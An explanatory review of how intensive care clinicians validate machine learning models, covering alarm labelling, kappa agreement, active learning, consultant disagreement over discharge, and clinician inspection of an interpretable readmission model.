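# Human-in-the-loop validation of clinical machine learning models by intensive care clinicians

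## What it means for intensive care clinicians to validate a model

In human-in-the-loop validation, clinicians use their own judgement to help test, correct or approve a machine learning model, either before a hospital uses it or during use. In intensive care, these clinicians are doctors, nurses, respiratory therapists and pharmacists. The models learn patterns from the records of past patients and apply them to current patients.

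An intensive care unit treats people whose organs have failed or may soon fail, such as patients on ventilators, in shock, after major surgery or with severe infection. Monitors continuously record heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Ventilators and infusion pumps log their settings, and laboratory results, scans and written notes are added through the day. *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021) notes that a doctor may have more than two hundred variables to consider for a patient on a ventilator. A specialist doctor usually leads the team. Nurses look after one or a few patients each and are often the first to notice a change. In many countries therapists manage the ventilators, and pharmacists check doses. These people know different things about the same patient, so it matters which of them validates a model.

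Most of the models make predictions. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, sorted 97 intensive care studies by purpose. Forty-six predicted outcomes such as death, 32 covered the early identification of events such as acute kidney injury or sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's overreaction to an infection), and 13 dealt with monitoring and diagnosis. Models also commonly predict readmission to the unit and whether a patient will manage without the breathing tube after it is removed (extubation).

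Only six of the 97 studies examined models that recommend treatment. These models often use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the sequence of actions that maximises a chosen outcome, and they may suggest ventilator settings or a balance between fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Biesheuvel, Dongelmans and Elbers (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine*, knew of no published study that had tested such a model prospectively. Recommendations are also harder to check than predictions, because clinicians can see whether a patient develops sepsis as predicted but not how the patient would have fared on a different dose.

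### Validation, use and oversight

The phrase "human-in-the-loop" comes from the wider field of machine learning, where it mostly concerns training. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as producing an accurate model at the lowest cost by adding human knowledge to the data, the training or the surrounding system. Validation is a narrower task. Medical papers also use the terms "doctor-in-the-loop" and "clinician-in-the-loop", often without defining them, so readers have to check the methods to find out what the doctor did.

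Statistical validation on past data does not require a clinician at the time of the test, so a model can perform very well before anyone who treats patients has seen its predictions. An analyst runs the model on records from the same hospital that supplied the training data (internal validation), or from another place or period (external validation), and compares its predictions with what happened.

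In ordinary use of a decision aid, clinicians weigh its output, such as a risk score, with everything else they know about the patient, but they don't score the model. Such use also doesn't show that the aid helps. In *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues (2021) reviewed 37 studies from across medicine and found no robust evidence that clinicians diagnose better with machine learning support.

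Human oversight is broader still. It means a person has the authority to overrule the model and is accountable for the decision. A consultant who may reject every recommendation is overseeing the model, but she validates it only if somebody records and examines her rejections. In human-in-the-loop validation, a clinician's judgement is used as evidence for or against the model, or to change it.

### Five points of entry

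A hypothetical model estimates, every hour, the chance that an adult in intensive care will develop sepsis within the next six hours. Clinicians can take part at five points in its development and use.

The labels come first. A label is the answer attached to a past record, here "sepsis" or "no sepsis". The model learns from these labels, and analysts later score it against them. Billing codes are an easy source of labels, but they are only a rough guide to what was wrong with a patient and are even less reliable about when it began. Two intensive care doctors could instead read the charts and settle each case by a stated procedure, which is called adjudication.

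Once the model exists, clinicians can inspect its learned rules or risk curves and remove or weaken the faulty ones, as intensive care doctors have done with a model of readmission. In the sepsis model they might find a curve on which risk falls when blood pressure is very low, which is physiologically backwards. This could happen because past patients with very low pressure were already receiving aggressive treatment, and the model learned to associate low pressure with the lower risk that the treatment produced. Inspection works only when people can read the model, which rules out many of the more complex designs.

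Clinicians can next judge the model's predictions before they influence anyone. Doctors and nurses might write down their own estimate of each patient's risk to compare with the model's. The hospital can also run the model silently on live patient data, with its output hidden from the treating team. The predictions then can't affect treatment, so the comparison is fair.

After launch, the model sends an alert whenever the predicted risk passes a set threshold, and the bedside clinician either confirms the alert or dismisses it, which records a decision that it needs no action. Several sepsis alert systems collect these responses. These responses are harder to interpret than judgements from silent running because the model now affects care. If an alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm, even though the alert may have helped prevent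 sepsis. This creates a feedback loop in which the model changes care and therefore the data, misleading whoever uses those data to evaluate or retrain it.

Finally, clinicians' corrections can go back to the developers. If nurses keep dismissing alerts for patients who have just had heart surgery, whose temperature and white cell count often rise without infection, the developers can relabel those cases and retrain the model, or raise the alert threshold for that group.

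Published guidance is thinnest at the two ends of this sequence. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, examined 32 frameworks for building, testing or reporting such tools in any branch of medicine. Nine made no recommendation about practitioners. None of the 32 suggested involving them in preparing the data, the phase closest to labelling, or in surveillance after a tool reaches the market, where most corrections would arise.

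### The measures, in one table

Suppose the sepsis model runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. The counts are invented.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No alert | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The other four in five alerts send somebody to a patient who is not developing sepsis. A higher threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more cases. If it gave 60 alerts, 24 of them correct, positive predictive value would double to 40% and sensitivity would drop to 48%.

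AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it stays the same however rare the condition is, which can make a model look more useful than it is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 developed sepsis, and the model caught the same share of cases and raised false alarms at the same rate, it would produce 8 correct alerts and about 167 false ones. Positive predictive value would fall below 5% with no change in AUROC.

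PR-AUC does reflect the difference. It is the area under the curve of precision (positive predictive value) against sensitivity across all thresholds, and its chance level equals the frequency of the outcome. A PR-AUC of 0.30 is therefore six times chance in the unit in the table, but no better than chance in a unit where 30% of patients develop sepsis.

A trial outside intensive care shows how widely these measures can differ. Biesheuvel and colleagues describe a Danish randomised trial, published in 2021, of a machine learning model that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The model recognised 85.0% of arrests against the dispatchers' 77.5%, but its positive predictive value was 17.8% against their 97.4%. Alerting the dispatchers did not significantly raise the share of arrests they recognised. Published intensive care studies seldom report the figures needed for this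 comparison. Hong and colleagues give different counts in their abstract and in a table, with AUROC reported in 61 or 57 of the 97 studies and positive predictive value in only 23 or 11.

All of these figures depend on somebody's decision about which patients in the table "developed sepsis". Suppose two doctors review the 200 alerts and conclude that 20 of the 160 counted as false were for real sepsis that had not been recorded. Positive predictive value rises from 20% to 30% and sensitivity from 80% to 86%, with no change to the model. But the gain in sensitivity may well be false, because the doctors read only the charts of patients with an alert. If there are another 20 unrecorded cases among the other 800 patients, sensitivity is really 67%. The clinicians' choice of which patients to review can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of their judgments.

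### How much evidence there is

Few intensive care models are developed far enough for bedside clinicians to check them in use. Van de Sande and colleagues reviewed 494 studies of such models in adult intensive care, published up to July 2020. Most (476, or 96.4%) were retrospective, meaning they used existing records. Eight were prospective observational studies and ten were clinical trials, five of them randomised. The reviewers found no study that evaluated outcomes with a model in routine care.

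Four years later, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) updated the review in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, adding 1,263 studies up to June 2024. They attribute most of the growth to retrospective work but give no new percentage for such work. Both reviews use a nine-level readiness scale adapted from NASA's technology readiness scale.

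| Readiness level | van de Sande and colleagues, to July 2020 | Berkhout and colleagues, July 2020 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to prototype (1–4) | 441 (89%) | 936 (74%) |
| External validation (5) | 35 (7%) | 302 (24%) |
| Live, output hidden from staff (6) | 8 | 5 |
| Feasibility in the workflow (7) | 0 | 5 |
| Clinical testing (8) | 10 | 15 |
| Routine care (9) | 0 | 0 |

The progress has been in external validation, which an analyst can do at a desk. Silent running, the safest way for clinicians to judge a model on live patients, was used in fewer studies in the later period than in the earlier one, although the total number of studies more than doubled. Public data explain part of the imbalance. Of the 1,215 newer studies that developed a model, 46% used MIMIC, a freely available American database of intensive care records. A researcher can train and test a model on it without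 meeting a clinician from the unit that might one day use the model. The models that reach the bedside also differ from the others. Thirteen of the 25 studies above level 5 analysed images or video, and none predicted mortality, the most common aim among the rest.

The share of studies at high risk of bias fell from 81% to 53% between the two periods, but this overstates the improvement in quality. The share at unclear risk rose from 7% to 37%, and the share at low risk barely changed (12%, then 11%). *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of systematic reviews from December 2025, also describes limited external evaluation and little evidence of real-world effect.

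Both counts leave out children, and the newer one also excludes models whose scope extends beyond intensive care, such as hospital-wide alert systems that also cover the unit. More fundamentally, readiness levels record a model's stage of development but not who checked it during that process. A retrospective study may rely on months of chart review by nurses, while a clinical trial may measure length of stay without assessing whether the alerts were right.

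Schwartz, Moy and colleagues (2021) examined 80 studies of tools for nurses and physicians anywhere in the hospital in their scoping review, *Clinician involvement in research on machine learning–based predictive clinical decision support*. Clinicians took part most often at the beginning of design and in its late stages. They took part less often in the middle stages, when developers would ask them to check labels or inspect a trained model.

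Mark Sendak and colleagues, who had worked on a hospital sepsis model, objected that the review defined involvement too narrowly and overlooked clinicians who coauthor the papers and work with the data scientists throughout. In *Response to: Looking for clinician involvement under the wrong lamp post* (2021), Schwartz and colleagues partly conceded the point, agreeing that they should have consistently described involvement as not widely reported, rather than not widely practised. Their search had also ended in October 2019, before the publication of three papers that the critics said were missing.

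Schwartz and colleagues maintained that papers should state what clinicians did, but reporting guidelines do little to encourage this. None of the guidelines that Evans and colleagues examined requires expert clinical input, and only 16% of the newer intensive care studies cited a reporting standard. The absence of clinicians from a paper is therefore weak evidence that none took part. Schwartz and colleagues also argued that a clinical coauthor cannot stand in for a practising user. A doctor who now does only research can judge whether a definition of sepsis makes medical sense, but is less well placed to judge whether a nurse with two unstable patients could act on the alert.

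## Labelling patient data and judging past alarms

Errors in the labels carry over into any test that uses them. If one label in ten is wrong, a model that is always right will score only 90%, and a model that has learned the labellers' mistakes can score higher. Results also depend on how the label is defined. An artefact is a reading caused by a loose sensor, movement or interference rather than by the patient's condition. *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine* (2020), a study from anaesthesia rather than intensive care, fitted the same types of model to several definitions of an artefact. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a neural network's agreement with the labels was 0.087 when they covered any artefact and 0.588 when they covered the artefacts that annotators marked retrospectively.

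### Labels from the record and labels from judgement

Some labels, such as whether and when a patient died, come straight from the record. Reintubation, when staff put the breathing tube back after extubation, is nearly as clear, although it depends on a clinician's decision and a colleague might have waited. Other labels, such as whether an alarm was true or whether a patient was fit for discharge, require someone to make a judgement.

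Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, distinguish two senses of "true alarm". An alarm can be technically true, or it can be actionable, meaning that staff intervene within a set time to counteract a deterioration. If a patient's oxygen saturation really drops below the limit for a few seconds and recovers unaided, the alarm is true but not actionable. The paper cites earlier research in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable.

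Klopfenstein and colleagues' hospital, the Charité in Berlin, had logged about 13.5 million alarm starts in intensive care, while the largest labelled set in the studies they reviewed held 12,671 alarms. They therefore wrote rules that derive the label from the patient's record. A low-oxygen alarm counts as actionable if staff step up breathing support within 30 minutes, or start or increase a relevant drug within 15. This makes labelling fast, but the record looks the same whether a nurse checked the patient and rightly did nothing or never heard the alarm. Staff also make mistakes in the records. Of 230,711 changes to a ventilation device or mode, they had wrongly documented 53,875 as happening while the device was on standby. Klopfenstein and colleagues rate the quality of rule-based labels as medium. They rate it as high when experts label alarms at the bedside as they happen, but that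 is too slow for large datasets.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

When two clinicians label the same cases, the share on which they agree overstates how well their judgements match, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians judge 100 alerts.

| | Clinician B: true | Clinician B: false | Total |
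|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: true | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Clinician A: false | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Suppose two clinicians judge the same 100 alerts and agree on 70, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each calls 55% of the alerts "true". If they answered at random at those rates, both would say "true" for 0.55 × 0.55 of the alerts and "false" for 0.45 × 0.45, giving a chance agreement of 0.505. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39, which means the clinicians achieved roughly two-fifths of the agreement possible beyond chance.

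Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the clinicians had both said "true" for 65 alerts and "false" for 5, and split the other 30 evenly as before, they would still have agreed on 70, but chance agreement would have been 0.68 and kappa only 0.06. Comparing kappas between units is therefore risky when the proportion of real alarms differs.

### Judging alerts from a simple plot

A step-down unit treats patients who are too ill for an ordinary ward but do not need full intensive care. Its monitors send an alert when a vital sign crosses a fixed limit. An expert labelling past alerts normally studies the charted vital signs around each one. In *Semi automated adjudication of vital sign alerts in step-down units*, Fiterau, Dubrawski and colleagues (2015) tested a shortcut in which the expert first sees a simple plot chosen by software.

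*Projection Retrieval for Classification* (Fiterau and Dubrawski, 2012) had set out a method for choosing such plots. To apply it to alerts, the software first reduces each alert to a list of features, such as the lowest oxygen saturation, the slope of the heart rate or the share of missing readings. A projection keeps only two or three of these features, so each alert becomes a dot on a plot that a person can read. The method never blends features, because a clinician can interpret the share of missing readings but not a weighted sum of twenty measurements.

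No single plot works for every alert, so the algorithm looks for a small set of plots. For each labelled alert and each candidate plot, it divides the distance to a near neighbour with the same label by the distance to a near neighbour with the opposite label. A low ratio means that the alert is closer to the neighbour that shares its label. The algorithm looks for plots that together give the labelled alerts low ratios. For a new alert, it calculates the ratio for both labels on every plot in the set and keeps the label and plot with the lowest ratio. If the new alert lies 0.2 units from a nearby artefact and 1.0 from a nearby real alert on one plot, the ratio is 0.2 for "artefact" and 5 for "real". If no other plot gives a lower ratio, the expert sees this plot, with the new alert among the artefacts.

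In an early application, *Automatic identification of artifacts in monitoring critically ill patients* (Fiterau, Dubrawski and colleagues, 2013) reported accuracy of 97.8% for breathing rate alerts, 91.2% for oxygen saturation and 88.6% for blood pressure. The plots also showed that the experts had mislabelled some alerts.

In the 2015 study, two experts independently judged 40 alerts from the plots alone and then judged them again from the charts.

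| Result | Breathing rate | Oxygen saturation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled correctly from the plot | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Needed the chart | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Chart contradicted the plot | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Experts disagreed | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Fiterau and colleagues estimate that the software roughly halved the labelling effort. But "correctly" here means that the plot led to the same answer as the chart. The same two experts read both, so they may have remembered what the plot suggested. The ten disagreements are a bigger problem, because viewing an alert more quickly does not show which expert is right. Seven of the ten concerned oxygen saturation, although with only 20 alerts of each type the difference may be due to chance.

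To handle such disputes, Hravnak, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Machine learning can classify vital sign alerts as real or artifact*, let a committee of four answer "unable to classify" when labelling 631 step-down unit alerts. This is an honest answer, but if developers then drop those alerts from the test, they score the model only on cases clear enough for experts to classify.

Voting is more common. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, an older study reposted in 2026, 15 doctors reviewed 222 alerts about the management of patients after heart surgery. Three doctors judged whether each alert was useful and whether they would act on it, and the majority answer became the label. A two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, so the labels don't show which alerts the doctors disagreed on.

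### Asking for fewer labels

Labelling takes experienced clinicians away from patients. Active learning reduces this work by having them label only the cases expected to improve the model most, usually those with the least certain predictions. Clinicians label a small batch of alerts, and developers train a model on it. Software then picks the next batch from alerts whose predicted chance of being real is near 50%, since a label adds little when the predicted chance is already 98%. The developers retrain the model and repeat the cycle until its performance stops improving.

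The clearest figures come from the same group's study of step-down care, *Artifact adjudication for vital sign step-down unit data can be improved using Active Learning* (2014). The researchers took 240 oxygen alerts that two experts had already labelled and let the algorithm select which labels to use as it learned. AUROC reached 0.85 with 18% of the labels, or roughly 40 alerts, and 0.88 with 25%. The reduction in labelling was simulated, because the experts had already labelled every alert. The researchers also compared four rules for selecting alerts, and the two results came from different rules. A team starting afresh would not know which one to use.

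Chen, Dubrawski and colleagues (2016), in *Using supervised machine learning to classify real alerts and artifact*, used active learning on a larger scale in a 24-bed trauma step-down unit. Four experts labelled 576 alerts for training and 397 for testing. For oxygen saturation, AUROC rose from 0.79 when the reading crossed the limit to 0.87 three minutes later. For breathing rate, it rose from 0.85 to 0.97. Active learning is a sensible way to choose training cases, but Chen and colleagues describe the test alerts as selected that way too. A random sample of the alerts the unit's staff would see would have been a fairer test, and the model might do better or worse in everyday use.

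Asking clinicians an easier question can also save labelling time. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Using Comparisons to Reduce Cost of Data Annotation*, proposed showing clinicians two step-down patients and asking which appears healthier, instead of asking for a severity score from 1 to 4. They calculated that a mix of comparisons and scores would raise labelling effort by 4% if a comparison took half as long as a score, but cut it by 16% if a comparison took a third as long and by 41% if it took a seventh as long. They did not measure how long either task takes.

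Clinicians can instead write down the rules they use and let software apply them. In *Weakly Supervised Classification of Vital Sign Alerts as Real or Artifact*, Dey, Goswami and colleagues (2022) turned a committee's rules into 19 short programs for labelling alerts from intensive care and step-down patients. One program compares the breathing rate on the monitor with the rate calculated from the raw breathing signal. It labels the alert real if the two rates are within 15% of each other, and an artefact if they are not. A statistical model estimates each rule's reliability from how the rules agree with one another, then combines their answers into a probability that the alert is real.

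Models trained on these labels performed about as well as models trained on hand-made labels. If a definition changes, as the definition of sepsis has, clinicians can revise the rules instead of relabelling every case. Rules can replace most expert labels in training, but Dey and colleagues still needed 423 hand-labelled alerts to test the method.

Labelling still takes a lot of effort. *Reducing annotation effort in patient-ventilator asynchrony detection with distance-based clustering* (2026) addresses this for breaths in which the patient and the ventilator are out of step, by having software group similar waveforms. None of these methods removes disagreement between experts. Active learning may concentrate it, because experts probably often disagree about the alerts that a model classifies with the least confidence. If only one clinician labels each of those alerts, the model will depend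 most on the least reliable labels.

### Labelling a whole admission

Some labels cover days of treatment rather than the minutes an alert lasts, so the labeller has to decide when the labelled period began and ended. Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care*, watched seven intensive care doctors, six of them junior, mark periods of weaning from the ventilator. The doctors used pens and printed tables because the researchers wanted to learn what a software tool would need to do. In one 45-minute workshop, each doctor marked the same five admissions from the MIMIC database. They all used the same definition of weaning, a reduction in ventilator support with the aim of extubation.

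The doctors worked iteratively, reading through the admission, marking a period, then rereading the data with the mark in place and often correcting the mark. Some started from extubation and worked backwards. The researchers used these observations to draw up 11 requirements for a labelling tool, including space for the labeller's reasons and confidence, a record of who made each label, and some data labelled by more than one person so that data scientists can compare labellers. The doctors in the workshop all labelled the same data, but Wac and colleagues report no measure of agreement between them.

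Working backwards also brings hindsight into the label. A doctor at the bedside does not know whether today's reduction in support will end in extubation, and a live model does not have that information either. The researchers also excluded patients who died in the unit or within 48 hours of leaving, so the doctors labelled only admissions that ended well.

The same team then built the software. *Evaluation of a Data Annotation Platform for Large, Time-Series Datasets* (2024) reports "relative agreement" between the participants and a decision tree trained on the participants' own rules. This is a weaker check than agreement between clinicians who worked separately.

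### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, examined how disagreement between clinicians affects models trained on their labels. Eleven intensive care consultants in Glasgow had each graded the same 60 hourly snapshots of patients from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). They saw six values: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, and the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades. They report a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, of 0.383 for the Glasgow data.

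They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 snapshots from a hospital in Bern, half from the last hour before a patient left the unit alive and half from the last hour before a patient died. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss' kappa was 0.267 for the patients who died and 0.174 for those discharged, which suggests that the consultants' standards differ more over discharge. This comparison is tentative because the consultants had given few E grades. Other types of model gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm does not explain the disagreement. Training on only 60 cases may have exaggerated the disagreement, however.

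Some of the differences arose because the consultants applied different standards, not because they were careless. Two of them graded so consistently that the models reproduced their grades well, but one gave a C to 3.3% of the snapshots and the other to 36.7%. Kappa between their two models was 0.27.

Combining the labels of all 11 consultants by majority vote made the results worse. The researchers scored each model by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. In the form they used, it equals the share of correct answers when every case gets one answer. The model trained on the majority vote scored 0.254. When they kept only the consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438, higher than the scores of almost all the individual models.

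Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that developers should check each expert's consistency before taking a vote. This is reasonable advice, but a score of 0.438 is still poor. Half of the test patients were discharged alive, so answering "discharge" every time would have scored 0.50. The models' scores were lowered because the test counted any grade between B and D as wrong. A consistent expert can also have poor judgement and apply the same bad rule every time.

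Another common practice is to let a senior colleague settle disputes. The researchers could not test this directly because the consultants were anonymous. Instead, they checked whether the models that best reproduced their own consultant's grades also performed best in Bern, and found a correlation of only 0.51. They suggest that there may therefore be no "super expert" in acute care, but the evidence is indirect because a consultant with predictable grades is not necessarily senior.

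### Is there a gold standard for discharge?

A gold standard is a reference answer that testers treat as correct. The patient's record provides one for death, but competent consultants can disagree about whether a patient is ready for discharge. Suppose a patient came off the ventilator yesterday, still needs a little oxygen and has a fast but steady heart rate. Six of eleven consultants might send her to the ward this morning, while the other five would keep her another night.

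Suppose six of eleven consultants judge a patient fit for discharge and five judge her not fit. A majority vote labels her "fit for discharge", just as it would if all eleven had agreed. A model that predicts "not fit" is then marked wrong, even though five consultants gave the same answer. If the testers instead pick one consultant at random to supply the label, even the best possible model will be right, on average, only six times in eleven on patients like her.

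The patient's later course does not settle whether she was ready to leave intensive care. If she goes to the ward and comes back two days later, the discharge may have been premature, or she may have deteriorated for an unrelated reason. If she does well on the ward, she would probably have done well in intensive care too, so the cautious consultants were not wrong about her safety. If she stays, nobody learns how she would have managed on the ward. The recorded discharge time does not settle the question either, because it can depend on whether the ward had a free bed.

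This decision therefore has no gold standard of the kind that exists for death. The same difficulty affects dismissals that developers reuse as labels, and experts also disagree about which of a model's rules are faulty. Testers can still learn something useful if they keep every consultant's answer and report both how often the model agrees with a consultant and how often the consultants agree with each other. If both figures are 70%, the model agrees with the consultants about as often as they agree with each other. If the model's figure is 90% and the consultants' is still 70%, the testers should find out why. They may have dropped the contested cases, or one consultant may have labelled both the training data and the test data.

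## Inspecting and editing a model before use

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. One program learned readable rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that acted on it would have sent home people who survived only because of that treatment.

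Testing the model on more past records would not have exposed the problem. Patients with asthma in the test records had also received intensive care, so a model that gave them a low risk would have scored well.

Caruana (2017) points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needs medical training to find the rule odd. But an odd rule can come from a coding error, a real protective effect or the way staff treat a group of patients, and it looks the same in all three cases. The project's doctors could explain this rule because they knew what happens to asthma patients who arrive with pneumonia. They also thought such patients notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

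The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, which the researchers could not interpret. On one dataset its AUROC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each variable a single weight. The researchers assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, but they decided not to use the network on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

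Whether the asthma rule is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana notes that an insurer estimating future costs would want to keep the pattern, because patients with asthma do die less often under current care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care. Clinicians therefore need to know how the hospital will use a model before they can judge it properly.

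### Reading the whole model

In model inspection, clinicians read and edit a trained model's rules or risk curves before the model is used, which lets them check it for every patient it might be applied to. Explaining a single prediction is different because it covers only one patient. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) describes explanations as simplified accounts of how the input values affect a model's output, such as a number showing how much each value contributed. A bedside screen might show that a patient's risk of readmission is 12%, mostly because of her age and low oxygen saturation. This helps a doctor decide what to do about that patient, and a later section covers how clinicians respond to such explanations. A doctor who sees only these explanations would not discover the asthma rule until the model was applied to a patient with asthma.

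For their 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues reused data from 14,199 patients in the pneumonia project to train an additive model that people can read in full. The model sums a separate risk score for each variable and for a few pairs of variables. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read. It had again learned the asthma pattern. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

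The curves also showed how hospitals had recorded the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the dataset contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently coded every normal rate as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients. A reader unaware of this might conclude that heart rate hardly matters within the normal range.

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair a faulty term. The developers can delete it, or an expert can redraw its curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training. He does not say why, but the model would probably then learn part of the same pattern from related variables, such as wheezing. If the variable stays in during training, people can see the problem in its curve and edit it.

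### Four hours with 85 risk functions

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues applied this approach to intensive care at the University Hospital Münster in Germany in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022). They used records of 15,589 adult stays between 2006 and 2019. After 5.7% of these stays, the patient died or returned to intensive or intermediate care within three days of moving to a ward.

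Their model was an explainable boosting machine, a modern form of additive model. It calculates risk as follows:

log-odds of readmission = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of readmission. β₀ is the baseline for every patient. Each fᵢ is a risk function, a curve that converts the value of one variable, such as age, into an amount to add or subtract. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a combination of two variables, and people read it as a coloured map instead of a curve. The program builds these functions from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones, so the curves can take almost any shape, while ordinary logistic regression allows only straight lines.

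In an invented example, the baseline is −2.8, which corresponds to a risk of 5.7%. A patient gets +0.3 because she had a breathing tube until shortly before discharge, +0.2 for her age and −0.1 for her sodium level. Her total is −2.4, or a risk of 8.3%. If the reviewers distrust the sodium curve, they can delete it without changing the other contributions.

The researchers had turned 169 variables into 1,423 features, such as the lowest oxygen saturation in the last 12 hours. That was too many curves for anyone to review, so software selected the 80 most useful single-variable functions and then added five two-variable ones. Three people inspected the 85 functions: a senior physician who worked in the units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. They agreed beforehand on four problems that could justify removing a function. For each function,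 they discussed what it showed, noted any of the four problems and decided whether to keep it. The work took four hours, or about three minutes per function.

| Problem | Functions with the problem | Of these, removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects an artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

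Some functions had more than one problem, so the rows add up to more than the true totals. The team found no problem with 52 functions, kept 15 despite a problem and removed 18. The team kept more than half of the functions that contradicted medical knowledge, because it removed a function only if the problem was clear and affected many patients.

The absence of any recorded disparity is weak evidence that the model is fair. Sex was available as a feature, but the software had not selected it. A curve for sodium or body temperature can't show whether the model works less well for women, so reviewers would need to compare its accuracy between groups.

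The clearest success involved partial thromboplastin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. One function gave a lower risk to patients whose longest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds, which makes little medical sense. While looking at charts of the values' distribution, the team realised that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The dip in risk was an artefact of the old procedure for heart surgery patients. The model may have been using clotting time to identify these patients, who often have a low risk of readmission. Values from before and after the change were not comparable, and the team removed all five functions based on clotting time.

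Hegselmann and colleagues report that no one had raised this problem before the inspection. A model trained on older records would have kept using these functions, and its predictions could have worsened without any visible fault. A clinician from another hospital might well have found the curve strange, but probably would not have known about the change in procedure.

The team removed other functions based on general medical knowledge. One gave a raised risk to patients whose haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) was between about 25% and 28.5%, but a reduced risk to patients just below that range, although a falling haematocrit should normally mean a higher risk. The team also removed all five two-variable functions because they could not work out what the combinations meant for a patient. One combined age with how much the blood's acid-base balance had varied over three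 days.

### Did inspection improve the Münster model?

Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that inspection increased the model's performance on unseen data, which they take as a sign that it will generalise better. Their figures only partly support this. They tested four versions of the model on the same held-out stays. The ± values are standard deviations across five time-based splits of the data.

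| Version | Functions | PR-AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single-variable functions | 1,423 | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| Selected single-variable functions | 80 | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| With five two-variable functions added | 85 | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| After inspection | 67 | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

The final model has a higher AUROC and PR-AUC than the model with the 85 functions that the team inspected. Compared with the model with all 1,423 functions, its AUROC is higher but its PR-AUC is clearly lower. Hegselmann and colleagues had chosen PR-AUC as their main measure because readmission is rare.

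The 80-function version is the most informative comparison. The program added the five two-variable functions after learning the others, and they made the model worse, so deleting them should roughly restore the 80-function model. A developer could have done that from the test scores without asking a doctor. The clinicians' additional contribution was removing 13 single-variable functions. Between the 80-function version and the final one, PR-AUC fell from 0.130 to 0.119 and AUROC barely changed. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, so the safest reading is that removing the 13 functions did little measurable harm and brought no measurable gain.

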